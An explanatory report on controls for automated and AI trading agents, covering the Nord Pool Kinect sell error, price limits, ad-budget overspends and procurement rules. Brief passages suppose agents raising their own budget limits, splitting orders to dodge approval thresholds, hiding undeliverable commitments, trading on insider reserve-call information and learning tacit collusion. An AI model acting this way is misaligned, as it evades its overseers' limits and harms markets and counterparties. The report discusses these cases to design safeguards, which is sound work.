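Kinect sold about 138,900 MWh that it didn't have. It had to pay buyers to take the electricity and then pay other producers to supply it. The table shows what each step could have cost, assuming it sold the same volume in every hour:

| Step | Price per MWh | Cost to Kinect |
|---|---|---|
| Selling at the actual average price | −€203.40 | €28 million |
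| Selling at the price floor all day | −€500 | €69 million |
| Buying back at a typical intraday price | €75 | €10 million |
| Buying back at the intraday maximum | €10,000 | €1.4 billion |

The price floor therefore capped the cost of the sale, but the intraday limit was so high that it gave Kinect almost no protection when it bought the electricity back. In a note to the Council of the European Union, Finland credited the generators with not taking advantage, since they asked for about €70 to €80 when they could have asked for nearly €10,000. Argus estimated Kinect's loss at €36.7 million. Kinect's parent company, World Kinect, expected a total cost of $50 million to $55 million, according to its *Form 8-K* (2023).

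Nord Pool's software also checked order size by comparing each member's orders with those from earlier days, and it flagged Kinect's offer with a red alarm. Staff would normally have phoned the member to ask whether the order was right. Montel's Norway editor, who had spoken to Nord Pool's chief executive, said the staff did not notice the alarm in time. A soft warning of this kind also failed at Citigroup in 2022, but at Nord Pool it was the exchange's staff who missed it.

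Other firms lost money too. Riku Merikoski, an analyst at the energy trader Axpo, told Montel that Finnish and Swedish producers had probably each lost tens of millions of euros. Power retailers also lost money because their customers used much more electricity than forecast. Merikoski could easily believe the total was well above €100 million. These are rough estimates, and part of the money went to households and firms whose contracts follow the auction price.

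Consumption that Friday was 1,000 to 1,400 MW higher than on Thursday in some hours, and fuses blew in a few places at the weak ends of local networks. Merikoski pointed out that Finns had been told for more than a year to respond to prices, and now had to decide whether a price was real. Software that controls heating or car charging would have the same problem, because if the price is its only input, it will switch everything on.

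Merikoski also thought Finland was lucky that Kinect had mistakenly sold power rather than bought it. The price floor was €560 below a normal price of €60, while the auction's upper limit of €4,000 was €3,940 above it. A mistaken purchase could therefore have cost seven times as much per MWh, and everyone else who bought at the auction price would have paid the inflated price too.

### Nobody had a duty to stop the order

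The Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority questioned Nord Pool on behalf of all the Nordic regulators in its *Request for information* (2023). It asked whether Nord Pool had identified the order before passing it on, who had decided what, and whether members' collateral kept up with a sudden jump in trading. It closed the inquiry in October 2024, finding in its *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) that Nord Pool had not violated any of its obligations under CACM, the EU regulation on electricity market coupling. A separate Finnish investigation into possible market abuse was still open then.

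Nord Pool's rules help explain how an exchange can let such an order through without breaking them. Its *Day-ahead Market Regulations* (2025) make members responsible for their own orders. If Nord Pool suspects a mistake, it may contact the member but has "no obligation" to do so. The rules let Nord Pool reopen bidding when prices in the Baltic states pass a set threshold, but the Nordic countries have no such threshold.

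Finland asked the European Commission to give exchanges the power and the duty to correct obvious mistakes. A revision of CACM was due for final adoption in 2026, according to Baltic Cable's *CACM 2.0*.

Nord Pool has since added volume limits and automatically rejects any order that exceeds them. By May 2024 its rules let members set a maximum volume to buy or sell in each area, and Nord Pool's *Volume limits* describes these limits as mandatory. Only users with special access can change a limit, so an ordinary trader, or an agent with an ordinary account, cannot raise it to get an order through. A member can also set the sales limit to zero, which would have stopped Kinect's offer to sell on a day when it only meant to buy.

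The block still depends on the member choosing a sensible limit. Nord Pool's staff can see the limits but do not change them, so a careless member could set one at 10,000 MW. The limits cover orders for single periods but not block orders, which tie several periods together. If a technical fault keeps Nord Pool from checking an order, the member remains responsible for it, which implies that an unchecked order can reach the auction.

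Quantity errors are easier to catch in electricity than in most goods that AI agents buy and sell, because physics limits the quantity. Nord Pool's good-practice guide *Erroneous orders* (2025) gives the example of a trader who offers 200 MW from a plant that can produce only 20 MW. A check against the plant's capacity catches this error whatever its cause. However, the tool described in the guide lets the trader confirm a flagged order and continue, an option that an AI agent should not have.

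The guide also recommends that a second person review the final bids. This suits a daily auction, where the reviewer has a few hours to read one set of bids, but would be impractical for software that changes its intraday orders every second.

### Price limits that can only widen

EU law says that wholesale electricity prices should have no upper or lower limit, but it lets exchanges apply technical limits in their auctions if these are wide enough not to restrict trade unnecessarily. At the time of the Finnish error, the range was −€500 to €4,000. This is far wider than any stock exchange's price band, so it blocks only extreme prices, and a badly wrong price can still fall within it.

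The limits widen automatically when prices approach them. Under *Decision No 02/2026* (2026) from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, the price must pass 70% of a limit (below −€350 for a floor of −€500) in at least two pricing periods, on at least two different days within 30 days. The new limit then takes effect after 28 days.

The ten hours at the floor in Finland all fell on the same day, so they could not have moved the limit by themselves. The two-day condition is a sensible defense against a single mistake, but a weaker one against software that repeats its mistake the next day.

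Prices met the test in spring 2026, and the floor dropped to −€600 per MWh starting with the May 28 auction, according to *Harmonised minimum clearing price for SDAC to be set to -600 EUR/MWh* (2026) by the NEMO Committee, which represents Europe's power exchanges. Each MWh that a firm sells by mistake at the floor now costs it €100 more. The limits do not narrow again when prices calm down, unlike the price bands on US stocks, which follow the market in both directions.

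Exchanges had proposed ignoring periods in which less than 5 MW changed hands, since one odd order could set the price. ACER refused because it thought the existing test already excluded isolated mistakes, and that keeping the price limit too low would discourage investment in power plants and in customers' ability to cut their use.

Finland has instead argued for a lower maximum price of €1,000 to €2,000, because extreme prices eventually reach households and raise the collateral that firms must post. It accepted that a lower limit would shut out the most expensive plants, as had already happened quickly in Australia.

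### Australia, June 2022: a cap below the cost of fuel

Australia's eastern power market has a very high ordinary price cap and a much lower emergency cap, which limits how much buyers can lose in a long crisis. The emergency cap applies when the sum of prices over seven days exceeds a set threshold. In 2022, that threshold was equivalent to an average price of about A$674 per MWh, and the emergency cap was A$300 per MWh.

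In early June, cold weather, broken-down coal plants and expensive fuel pushed prices up. The cap took effect in Queensland on June 12 and in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia the next day. It was below many plants' fuel costs. For example, if gas costs A$40 a gigajoule, a plant that burns 10 gigajoules per MWh spends A$400 on fuel for each MWh and can sell it for no more than A$300.

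Many generators responded by withdrawing their plants from the market. They could claim compensation for costs above the cap, but only afterward, and payment was somewhat uncertain. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs both the market and the power system, then had to order individual plants to run. It was soon directing about 5,000 MW this way. On June 15 it suspended the whole market for the first time, saying it could no longer operate the market reliably.

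The suspension lasted until June 24, and the power stayed on. AEMO continued to tell plants when to run and paid them scheduled prices based on averages from the preceding weeks. It compensated plants whose costs were higher. Regulators later doubled the emergency cap to A$600.

The cap limited the price of each MWh for buyers, as its designers intended, but it failed because nobody had linked it to production costs. A price cap in any other market can stop trade in the same way, but few buyers need their goods as urgently as a hospital needs electricity.

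### Texas, February 2021: four days at the maximum

During a severe winter storm in Texas, so many power plants and gas supplies failed that the grid operator, ERCOT, began cutting off customers early on February 15, 2021. At the worst point, it had disconnected about 20,000 MW of demand.

The pricing software treated the disconnected customers as if they no longer wanted electricity. Demand therefore looked lower than it was, and prices at times fell far below the $9,000 per MWh maximum even though millions of people had no power. The state's utility commission decided that these prices made no sense and ordered ERCOT to hold the price at $9,000, so that every plant able to run would have a reason to do so and large users would cut back.

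The high price could not restart frozen plants. ERCOT stopped ordering blackouts shortly before midnight on February 17 but kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of February 19. Texas's independent market monitor estimated the extra charges for those roughly 33 hours at $16 billion, although contracts between firms offset much of this. A large electricity cooperative went bankrupt. The commission declined to correct the prices, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld its orders in 2024.

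A price cap doesn't limit a buyer's losses if the price can stay at the cap indefinitely. At $9,000 per MWh, a retailer that needs 100 MW pays $900,000 an hour, or almost $30 million over 33 hours. It can't protect itself by stopping its purchases, because its customers keep using electricity. A daily spending cap on software that buys power for the retailer wouldn't limit losses either. If the software reaches the cap at noon, the retailer still has to pay for whatever its customers use in the afternoon, probably at the balancing price. Reaching the cap should therefore bring in a person instead of just ending all purchases.

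Texas has since cut the maximum to $5,000. Both crises show how a rule designed to contain losses can go wrong when supply is short, although neither began with a faulty algorithm.

### Stopping the trading but not the power

Halting a power auction requires a fallback plan prepared in advance, because people keep using electricity and someone has to decide which plants will supply it. Investors, by contrast, still own the same shares after a stock exchange closes for a day.

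The Nordic and Baltic exchanges have a simpler fallback for their auction than AEMO's plan, which was to give the orders itself. If they have to run the auction separately from the rest of Europe and have no result by 8 p.m., they reuse the prices and volumes from an earlier day, usually the previous working day. The reused schedule will be somewhat wrong, but firms can correct it in intraday trading, and it is much safer than having no schedule.

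Europe used another part of the plan on June 25, 2024, when one exchange failed to deliver its orders to the shared auction. According to Nord Pool's account the next day, most of the continent reopened bidding for 15 minutes and ran the auction without the missing orders. Nord Pool published final prices for the central region at 2:11 p.m. The Nordic and Baltic countries waited for the exchange to fix its fault, then reopened bidding for 20 minutes and had final prices at 5:45 p.m., about five hours late.

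Merikoski said after the Kinect error that even a five-hour delay would have been trivial compared with the harm the error caused. The 2024 failure supports this, since the Nordic market coped with a delay of that length. The two cases were handled differently because the procedures covered missing orders but not mistaken ones. A longer wait would have been riskier, because plants need time to prepare for the next day.

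The exchanges told ACER that prices may spike when one exchange drops out of an auction, because its members' orders no longer count. ACER agreed that such prices should not widen the price limits, and changed the rules in 2026 to prevent this.

A kill switch also needs a fallback, simple software that takes over and carries out the commitments the agent has already made. Suppose an AI agent runs a 10 MW battery and has committed to discharge it from 6 p.m. to 8 p.m. If the operator shuts the agent down at 5 p.m., the agent should place no more orders, but the battery must still discharge. Otherwise the grid loses 10 MW when it needs the power. If 200 such batteries used the same agent and all shut down together, the grid would lose 2,000 MW, more than the largest nuclear reactor produces.

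Cancelling open orders can also cause trouble. Nord Pool's guide advises members to submit an approximate "safety bid" well before the auction and then refine it. If their systems fail, the rough bid still counts, so the auction doesn't clear without their supply or demand.

### The EU's rules for trading software

A 2024 revision of REMIT, the EU law against abuse of wholesale energy markets, added duties for firms that trade by algorithm. Fingrid's *Market Surveillance Webinar* (2025) explains that the new rules cover software that decides, with little or no human involvement, whether to place an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it after submission. An AI agent that chose only the price of an order would therefore be covered. The rules exclude programs that only pass a person's order to an exchange.

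The firm must have effective controls, including limits that prevent mistaken orders, and must test and monitor its systems. It must notify the authorities that it uses such software and be able to show the regulator its trading strategies, limits and test results. These duties resemble those of investment firms under RTS 6, and they apply even in the balancing market, where the grid operator is the buyer.

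REMIT's definition of market manipulation includes orders that give false signals about supply, demand or price, and it does not require intent, so good controls do not excuse a bad order. *REMIT fine in Lithuania* (Aviv, 2026) reports that Lithuania's regulator fined the country's grid operator, Litgrid, €21,500 over a mistaken sell order in 2022. A firm whose AI agent misleads the market by accident could face the same charge.

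A firm can make its own mistake worse by trying to hide it. In 2021 the Norwegian zinc producer Boliden Odda sold the grid operator a promise to cut its electricity use on request, then found that it couldn't, because maintenance had already stopped production. In one of the two weeks concerned, it raised its price so that the grid operator would be unlikely to call on it, instead of reporting the problem. The regulator fined it 5 million kroner (about €400,000). An agent that learns from penalties for failed deliveries might well discover the same tactic. Its instructions should require it to report any promise it can't keep, and a check outside the agent should compare each offer with what the equipment can currently do.

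### Batteries that bid for themselves

Batteries suit automated trading because they can earn money in several markets but can use each unit of stored energy only once. Software must decide whether to sell now, wait for a better price or hold the energy in reserve for the grid operator. Fingrid reports that several firms already run batteries in both its balancing markets and other markets, and that the balancing markets bring in much of their revenue.

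It is hard for the regulator to tell when a high price becomes abuse. A firm that can influence the market needs a legitimate reason to hold back capacity or to price it above the cost of supplying one more unit. For a battery operator, that reason is often opportunity cost, the profit it gives up elsewhere.

Fingrid gives a simplified example of a 10 MW battery. The owner expects to earn €150 per MW in a given period from ordinary day-ahead and intraday trading. If it instead reserves the battery for the grid operator, it expects to earn €140 per MW from supplying balancing energy. It can therefore justify a reservation fee of €150 − €140 = €10 per MW, which leaves it no worse off. It cannot justify adding €50 to the day-ahead price just because buyers will pay it.

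A program that looks only at profit won't account for the difference. It could learn by trial and error that adding €50 increases profit, just as the pricing programs in the earlier simulations learned not to undercut one another. A price limit of several thousand euros would be far too high to prevent this. The firm would have to make the software calculate its price from permitted costs and keep a record of the calculation, which Fingrid already advises it to do.

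Even then, the permitted costs are not entirely clear. On one slide, Fingrid counts the cost of charging the battery as a running cost. On another, it treats the price paid to charge it in intraday trading as a sunk cost, which the owner may not use to set its balancing price. A person would ask the regulator which applies, but software would follow its developer's choice in thousands of bids.

Battery operators can also learn things that other traders don't know. In Germany, the grid operators do not announce in real time when they call on reserves. A firm that receives such a call knows that the grid is short of power, sometimes 30 minutes before the rest of the market, and could buy electricity before the price rises, which would be insider trading. An AI agent that handles both the reserves and the intraday orders may start doing this without anyone telling it to, because the calls predict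 the price. Fingrid suggests running the two activities separately or publishing the information.

### Too many orders for the platform

Trading software can harm a market even when each order it sends is correct. Europe's exchanges share one platform for intraday trading, and since 2024 it has received far more orders than its designers planned for. After a serious failure in September 2025, Nord Pool cut the load from its own members by 2.5 to 3 million orders a day. According to Nord Pool's *Ensuring SIDC continuous trading stability through effective and fair corrective measures* (2026), the platform's total soon returned to its earlier level and then kept rising. Nord Pool thinks traders may have moved their orders to other exchanges, but says the causes need more investigation.

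One proposed remedy limits how many orders an exchange may send for each completed trade. Nord Pool objects that traders can avoid the limit by switching exchanges, or by making many tiny trades of 0.1 MWh, which lower the ratio of orders to trades but add to the processing load. It says members have reported doing this. Nord Pool has a commercial interest in opposing the limit, which would hurt exchanges whose members trade mainly by algorithm. Still, anyone who limits AI agents by a ratio should expect them to find the same loophole.

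Nord Pool would prefer to start by publishing less of the order book and raising the smallest price step from 1 cent to 10 cents. A bigger step would discourage software from outbidding rivals by a cent at a time. If that didn't work, the platform could limit each trader to 50 order messages a second at busy times, and then to 20. The limit would apply to the trader on every exchange, so traders couldn't avoid it by switching exchanges.

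The NEMO Committee's *Status of corrective measures* says that the exchanges are pursuing both the ratio and a limit on each trader's orders. Traders could try the 10-cent step in a test system from June 22 to August 28, 2026, but the committee will judge it only after a live-market trial, because a test system can't fully show how traders will change their behavior.

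## Advertising auctions: bid caps, budgets and runaway spending

An auction for an advertising slot starts when someone opens a web page and ends before the page finishes loading. Traders in a power auction have a few hours to catch a mistake, but here only software can check the bids, and there is no time for a halt or batch interval. Most of the protection therefore has to come from limits the advertiser sets in advance.

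### One slot, from page load to payment

Suppose a reader opens a news article with one empty advertising slot. The publisher's software sends an exchange a bid request that describes the slot. According to PPC Land, the request contains nothing about the buyers' campaigns. The exchange passes the request to the buyers' software, and each interested buyer replies with a price and an advertisement. Buyers usually quote prices per thousand impressions, where an impression is one showing of an advertisement.

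A publisher sets a floor price of $2 per thousand impressions. A game maker bids $1.50, a bank $3 and a shoe shop $4. The exchange discards the $1.50 bid and shows the shoe shop's advertisement. In a first-price auction, the shop pays its own bid, or 0.4 cents for the impression. In a second-price auction, it pays the next-highest bid, or 0.3 cents. Google moved its main auctions for display advertising from second-price to first-price in 2019, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022).

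A single bad bid costs almost nothing, but many of them can add up to a large loss. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the New York Times website alone sold more than 25 million impressions a day in late 2021, even assuming only one advertisement per page.

### Software that sets the bids

Few advertisers choose each bid themselves. In automated bidding, the advertiser states a goal and some limits, and software sets the bids. The software may belong to the advertising platform or to an outside firm (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*).

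Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, give the example of an advertiser who wants as many sales as possible at no more than $2 of advertising each. The software predicts the chance that a click will lead to a sale. If the chance is 5%, the click is worth 10 cents. The software then bids

bid = m × value

where m is a multiplier that it applies to every slot. It raises m while the average cost per sale is below the target and lowers m when the cost is above it, much as a thermostat controls a heater.

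A target cost is much weaker than a limit price. Because the target is an average, the software overpays for some slots by design. Suppose an advertiser bids full value in second-price auctions and wins slots worth a total of $8 for $7. Raising every bid by a sixth also wins another slot, worth $7, at a price of $8. The advertiser has now paid $15 for $15 of value, which is exactly on target, but lost a dollar on the last slot.

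AI agents built on language models mostly work one level above these auctions. They choose settings for a keyword or a whole campaign, so they can take seconds over each decision, as *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) notes. In one design, *HOBA* (2026), a language model sets a campaign's parameters and a validation layer catches malformed output before it affects the bids. Well-formed output can still contain a setting that is ten times too high.

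### The limits and their exchange counterparts

| Advertising control | Exchange counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bid cap | Limit price | Every slot differs, so one cap is too high for some and too low for others |
| Floor price | Lower edge of a price band | The publisher sets it to protect its own revenue, and there is no upper edge |
| Daily budget | Cumulative pre-trade check | The platform may exceed it on a busy day |
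| Pacing, which spreads a budget over time | Software that spreads a large order over the day | It aims to spend the whole budget |
| Pausing a campaign | Kill switch | It cannot take back advertisements that people have already seen |

An advertising platform that sells its own slots also has different incentives from a stockbroker, because it earns money from each impression, including the ones an agent buys by mistake.

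### How far Google may exceed a daily budget

An advertiser's daily budget on Google is only an average. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns can cost up to twice the daily budget on any one day and up to 30.4 times the daily budget in a month. A daily budget of $10 therefore allows up to $20 in a day and $304 in a month. Google introduced the doubling rule in October 2017 (Optmyzr, *AdWords can now spend twice your daily budget*).

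Google's systems occasionally detect too late that a campaign has reached its limit. If a campaign with a $20 daily limit receives $23 worth of clicks, Google bills $20 and covers the other $3. Covering the excess gives Google a good reason to stop a campaign at its limit, but no such reason to stop it sooner, while the advertiser is still paying for every click, useful or not.

An agent could easily overlook two exceptions. Campaigns that pay only for conversions (sales or other actions the advertiser wants) have a monthly spending limit but no daily one. Google also still aims to spend the full monthly amount when a campaign runs only on certain days. An agent might expect a $10 daily budget on two days a week to cost about $87 a month, but Google could spend $20 on each of those days, or about $174 a month.

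These limits also stop being guardrails if the agent can change them. *The week AI agents got the ad account* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI agents gained write access to live campaigns in late August 2026. On Google, raising the average daily budget also raises the spending limits, so an agent with permission to edit budgets can raise its own limits. Changing the budget should require a login that the agent doesn't have. This matters even more when a company rents its agent, since the company may be able to read the agent's reasoning but not replace the agent, as *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* observes.

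### A wrong target at full speed

Suppose a shop has an average daily budget of $100 and wants to spend at most $10 on advertising per sale. Two clicks in a hundred lead to a sale, so it can pay up to 20 cents per click. Its agent then enters a target of $100 instead of $10. The bidding software now bids $2 per click, and in first-price auctions the shop pays that much.

At this price the shop can win 1,000 clicks an hour. If pacing fails to slow its spending, it reaches Google's $200 daily limit in six minutes, with 100 clicks and probably two sales. Those clicks are worth $20, so the shop wastes $180. If the error lasts a month, it spends $3,040 and wastes about $2,736.

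Tighter limits would have helped on the first day, assuming the shop could still win enough clicks to reach them:

| Limits in force | Spent | Wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit of $200 | $200 | $180 |
| Daily limit and a bid cap of 30 cents | $200 | $67 |
| Hourly limit of $12.50, error found after two hours | $25 | $22.50 |
| Hourly limit and bid cap, error found after two hours | $25 | $8 |

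The hourly limit is three times the shop's normal hourly spending, which leaves room for a busy hour. The limit works only if someone is watching. Sales lag behind clicks, so a poor return on the first morning may not look like a fault.

### Google's blank advertisement, December 2018

On the evening of December 4, 2018, a plain yellow rectangle appeared on a huge number of websites and apps in the United States and Australia. A trainee learning to use Google's ad-buying system had submitted a live order, according to the BBC's *Google trainee puts up dummy advert by mistake*. In a statement carried by Marketing Mag's *Google training exercise results in multi-million dollar mistake*, Google confirmed that a training exercise had led to real spending for about 45 minutes and promised to pay the publishers and add safeguards.

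The order offered more than $25 per thousand impressions when the usual price was $2 to $4, according to two sources cited in Neowin's *Google trainee potentially causes firm $10 million in losses after goof*. AdExchanger's *Multimillion-Dollar Oops! Google Will Pay Publishers* confirmed spending of at least $1.6 million, and its sources thought the total might exceed $10 million. One firm that manages advertising for publishers saw hourly spending rise by 840%. The ad, a yellow rectangle, took slots from other advertisers.

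At $25 per thousand, $1.6 million buys 64 million impressions. A $5 bid cap would have cut the cost of those impressions to $320,000, and the order would probably have lost many of the auctions. An upper price band at the exchanges could have done the same.

But a spending cap of perhaps $100 on the training account fits best. It would have had to apply in Google's buying system before any bid went out, because the purchases went through at least two exchanges and neither had a record of the total. It would also have had to count bids still in progress, because spending exceeded $35,000 a minute.

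Publishers had little reason to report the problem because their revenue was rising sharply, though many feared they would never be paid, according to AdExchanger. Google covered the cost of its mistake.

### Meta's overspending fault, April 2023

The second failure began at 1 a.m. Pacific time on April 23, 2023. Meta posted a notice, reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023), that spending and delivery had become more variable, mainly on Facebook. It also temporarily stopped showing advertisements on its Audience Network, which places them in other companies' apps. Triple Whale, a data firm, found that average spending by about 2,300 US shops was 147% higher than on a typical Sunday (Silicon Republic). One online retailer's $13,000 budget was gone in three hours, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending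 glitch*.

Meta's rules at the time let it exceed an advertiser's daily budget by up to 25%. The company told Gizmodo that it had no evidence of exceeding that limit. That may well be true, but many advertisers still lost a lot of money.

AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* reports that many advertisers relied on cost caps, which limit what they pay for a given audience or result, and set their daily budgets very high so that their ads would not stop running on a good sales day. When the cost caps stopped working, only those high budgets limited spending. One clothing maker usually spent between $50 and $150 on a Sunday but had a $10,000 budget. Meta charged it $12,500, or 125% of that budget.

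Reports conflict on whether Meta's overspend glitch affected companies with cost caps. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* stated that it did not. Meta declined to explain the fault.

A daily budget of $1,000 would have limited the clothing maker's loss to $1,250, because Meta allows spending to exceed the daily budget by 25%. The business had spent more than $5,000 on a few exceptional days, so the owner would have had to raise the budget by hand on those days, which seems a minor inconvenience. Meta's system could have enforced the $1,000 budget, since it apparently kept spending within the existing daily budget plus the 25% allowance.

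An advertiser could guard against a failure of Meta's budget control by running its own monitoring program outside the platform. The program would compare each hour's spending with spending on the same weekday in earlier weeks, and pause the campaign if the difference was too large. This still depends on Meta reporting the spending promptly and obeying the pause. A prepaid balance with no automatic top-up would be a firmer limit.

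Meta also decided who got refunds, reviewing claims case by case. Six agency executives told AdExchanger they expected to get back half to two-thirds of the day's spending, probably as credit for more advertising. Meta rejected the clothing maker's first request. Refunds began on May 12, but Bloomberg found the amounts inconsistent. Meta had a conflict of interest because it was the seller in 2023 and every refund reduced its revenue, whereas Google was the buyer in 2018 and paid for its error in full. A designer could remove that conflict by agreeing on the refund rule in advance, as Google does for spending over the limit, or by having an outsider judge the claims.

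### When bidding programs react to one another

Sound limits and correct targets don't guarantee a stable market. Each program's costs depend on its rivals' bids, and the rivals are adjusting too.

Paes Leme and colleagues modeled this with second-price auctions in which every program had the exact value of each slot and changed only its multiplier. The bids always settled with two programs but could cycle forever with three.

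For example, suppose three competitors are linked in a ring, where A's bids set the price that B pays, B's set the price for C, and C's set the price for A. When A bids more, B's costs rise, so B bids less. C then pays less and bids more, which raises A's costs, so A bids less and the cycle runs in reverse. Each program still meets its target on average over a long enough period, so an advertiser who reads only the monthly report would see nothing unusual.

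*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proved that the bids can also be chaotic: a tiny difference at the start, such as a rounding error, grows until prediction becomes impossible. Even two programs competing for two items can be chaotic if they adjust their multipliers in large enough steps. Smaller steps would remove that cause, but in more complex markets the chaos persists even when the programs adjust continuously.

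Anagnostides and colleagues summarize two earlier papers that put an upper bound on how much value such instability can destroy. The papers measure the value of an outcome by what advertisers would be willing to pay for the slots they win, and show that certain bidding programs achieve at least half the maximum, whether or not their bids ever settle. This bound describes the worst case and doesn't estimate the usual loss, but losing nearly half would still be very bad.

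Swings like these make recent prices a poor reference for setting a price band. A fixed bid cap still limits an agent's bids however erratic the other bidders become, though it doesn't stabilize the market.

### Low bids that nobody agreed on

Bidding programs can also learn to keep prices down, just as the sellers in the pricing simulations learned to keep them up. Publishers lose revenue as a result.

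Banchio and Skrzypacz had two Q-learning programs bid against each other a million times for an item that both valued at 1. The programs could choose any of 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Across 1,000 experiments, the seller's average revenue at the end was 0.95 per auction under second-price rules and 0.24 under first-price rules.

The auction format affects bids because it changes what a winner learns. Suppose one program bids 0.60 and the other 0.30. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the losing bid of 0.30, so lowering its own bid saves nothing. In a first-price auction, it pays 0.60, and by experimenting it finds that 0.35 wins just as often. The loser then searches for a better bid. If both end up at 0.35, each wins as often as when both bid 0.30 but pays more, so they tend to drift back down. The programs kept no record of past auctions and could not plan to punish a rival for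 bidding more.

Telling both programs the lowest bid that would have won made the collusion disappear. Each could then work out what its other possible bids would have earned, and low bids no longer looked attractive. Google began giving buyers this information when it switched to first-price auctions. But among sellers that set prices, showing agents their rivals' prices seemed to make collusion worse, so a designer shouldn't assume that more information always helps or always harms competition.

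A third bidder raised revenue in the first-price auctions but did not end the collusion. A publisher can also protect itself with a price floor. With a floor of 0.50, it would receive at least twice the colluding programs' average price for every slot it sold. The programs were very simple and had identical, constant values. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes the low revenue as a result for specific versions of Q-learning.

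### Spending controls in the standards for buying agents

Advertising agencies say people remain in charge of their AI agents. At a panel in November 2026, an executive at WPP Media, a large agency, said no task should be fully autonomous. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) asks whether the software enforces this human control. Two sets of standards are meant to make such enforcement possible.

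Yahoo, PubMatic, Scope3 and other advertising technology firms founded the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), according to Digiday. The buyer registers a plan with a separate governance service. The plan might authorize $500,000, with 55% for online video, 30% for display and 15% for audio. The service checks what the agent intends to do before the agent looks for ad slots, then checks the actual order before the agent buys. It can approve, refuse or attach conditions, and the buyer can require a person to review every action.

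The seller must run its own check of the order with the governance service, so a faulty agent cannot skip the step. By default, the seller does not see the total budget, which keeps it from pricing up to the limit. A buyer's own rules can add restrictions to the shared policies but cannot relax them.

The running total increases when someone reports a completed purchase. Unless the service reserves money at approval, two $300,000 orders could both be approved under a $500,000 plan. AdCP still labels this part of the protocol experimental.

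IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical standards body, has its own Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). Version 2.3, released in July 2026, deals with agents that invented a price when market data was missing. PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* explains that it records where each price came from, so a firm can reject any without a real source. A similar check might have helped Citigroup in 2022, when missing data led its software to fill in a price of −1. According to TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising*, any step that commits money now follows fixed rules, and amounts outside set thresholds need human approval.

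The pacing controls are less reassuring. IAB Tech Lab's *Budget Pacing & Reallocation* describes a buying agent that compares spending so far with what it would be if the budget were spent evenly over the campaign. The agent issues a warning when spending is 10% above plan and a critical alert at 25%. The critical alert can automatically pause the campaign.

The documentation gives the example of a $150,000 campaign that runs from July to September. By August 15, it has spent $68,000, compared with about $74,000 planned. A fault that began that day could add more than $24,000 in spending before the total reached the 25% threshold. An hourly or daily spending limit would take effect much sooner.

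The same example has a second weakness. Display advertising is about 26% over its share of the plan, while television is about 19% under. The campaign as a whole is slightly behind, so it triggers no overspending alert. The agent proposes to move almost $6,000 from television to display, on the assumption that display is spending efficiently. If display is overspending because of a wrong target, the move would give the faulty channel more money to spend. A single proposal can move up to 30% of the total budget. Human approval is off by default, and anyone who adopts the software should turn it on.

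Neither standard covers the whole market. PYMNTS's *Ad Industry Moves to Set Rules Before AI Agents Control Media Budgets* reported that use of AdCP was limited and that people still directed most advertising budgets. PPC Land noted in July that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and The Trade Desk differed in their support for the competing frameworks. On any platform that doesn't check the plan, the advertiser needs a separate budget that the agent can't change.

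## Procurement: ceilings, suspiciously low bids and buying agents

A firm or public body can often spend weeks choosing a supplier, so people have time to check a purchase, unlike in advertising, where a slot is gone in moments. Procurement has long had rules much like those of the exchanges, and its record shows how sellers get around them.

### Tenders and reverse auctions

In a tender, the buyer describes what it needs and suppliers send sealed offers by a deadline. The buyer opens all the offers at the same time, as in a batch auction, so no supplier gains by replying first. In a reverse auction, suppliers see the lowest price so far and bid it down until nobody will go lower.

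The bidding format affects how much a seller's agent can lose by mistake. Suppose three suppliers make a part at a cost of $10.00, $10.40 and $11.00, but the third supplier's agent reads its cost as $1.10. In a sealed tender, it might offer $1.30 and lose $9.70 on every part. In a reverse auction, it only has to undercut the last rival, who stops at $10.00, so it might win at $9.90 and lose $1.10 on every part. But if two agents make the same mistake, they can bid each other down to little more than a dollar.

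Buyers often set a ceiling, the most they will pay for the contract, which works like a limit price. Many also have approval thresholds. An employee might spend up to $1,000 alone but need a manager's signature for anything larger. An agent that learns that larger orders take two days could split a $4,800 purchase into five orders of $960, much as Citigroup's staff split an oversized order in 2018. The threshold should apply to the agent's total spending with one supplier, or for one purpose, over a month or more.

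### When an offer looks too cheap

A price ceiling does not block offers that are too low. A very low offer may come from an efficient supplier, but it may also come from one that has misread the job or plans to demand more money once work has started.

Under Article 69 of EU Directive 2014/24, reproduced in *Title II Rules on Public Contracts*, a public buyer must require a supplier to explain a tender that appears abnormally low. The supplier might point to a cheaper manufacturing process or unusually good terms from its own suppliers. The buyer may reject the tender on price grounds only if the evidence doesn't account for the low price.

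The directive sets no figure for "abnormally low". Geldards' *ECJ hands down judgment on abnormally low tenders* describes a case about whether the duty to investigate suspect tenders applies when only two firms have bid, which leaves little to compare. The EU's top court confirmed that buyers must identify and investigate such tenders, but, as the procurement lawyer Sanchez-Graells points out, they don't generally have to reject them.

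This resembles a price band that sends an outlying order to a person instead of refusing it. It works well for honest mistakes, because a supplier asked to justify $1.30 for a part that costs $11 will probably find the error. But if the supplier's AI agent writes the reply, it may produce a plausible explanation for almost any price, so the buyer should ask for documents or for confirmation from a person at the supplier.

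### Italy's band around the average

Italy tried to replace this judgment with a formula. From 1999 to June 2006, it required average-bid auctions for almost all public works contracts with a ceiling below €5 million. Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, explain that public buyers like such rules because they leave officials no discretion that a bribe could influence.

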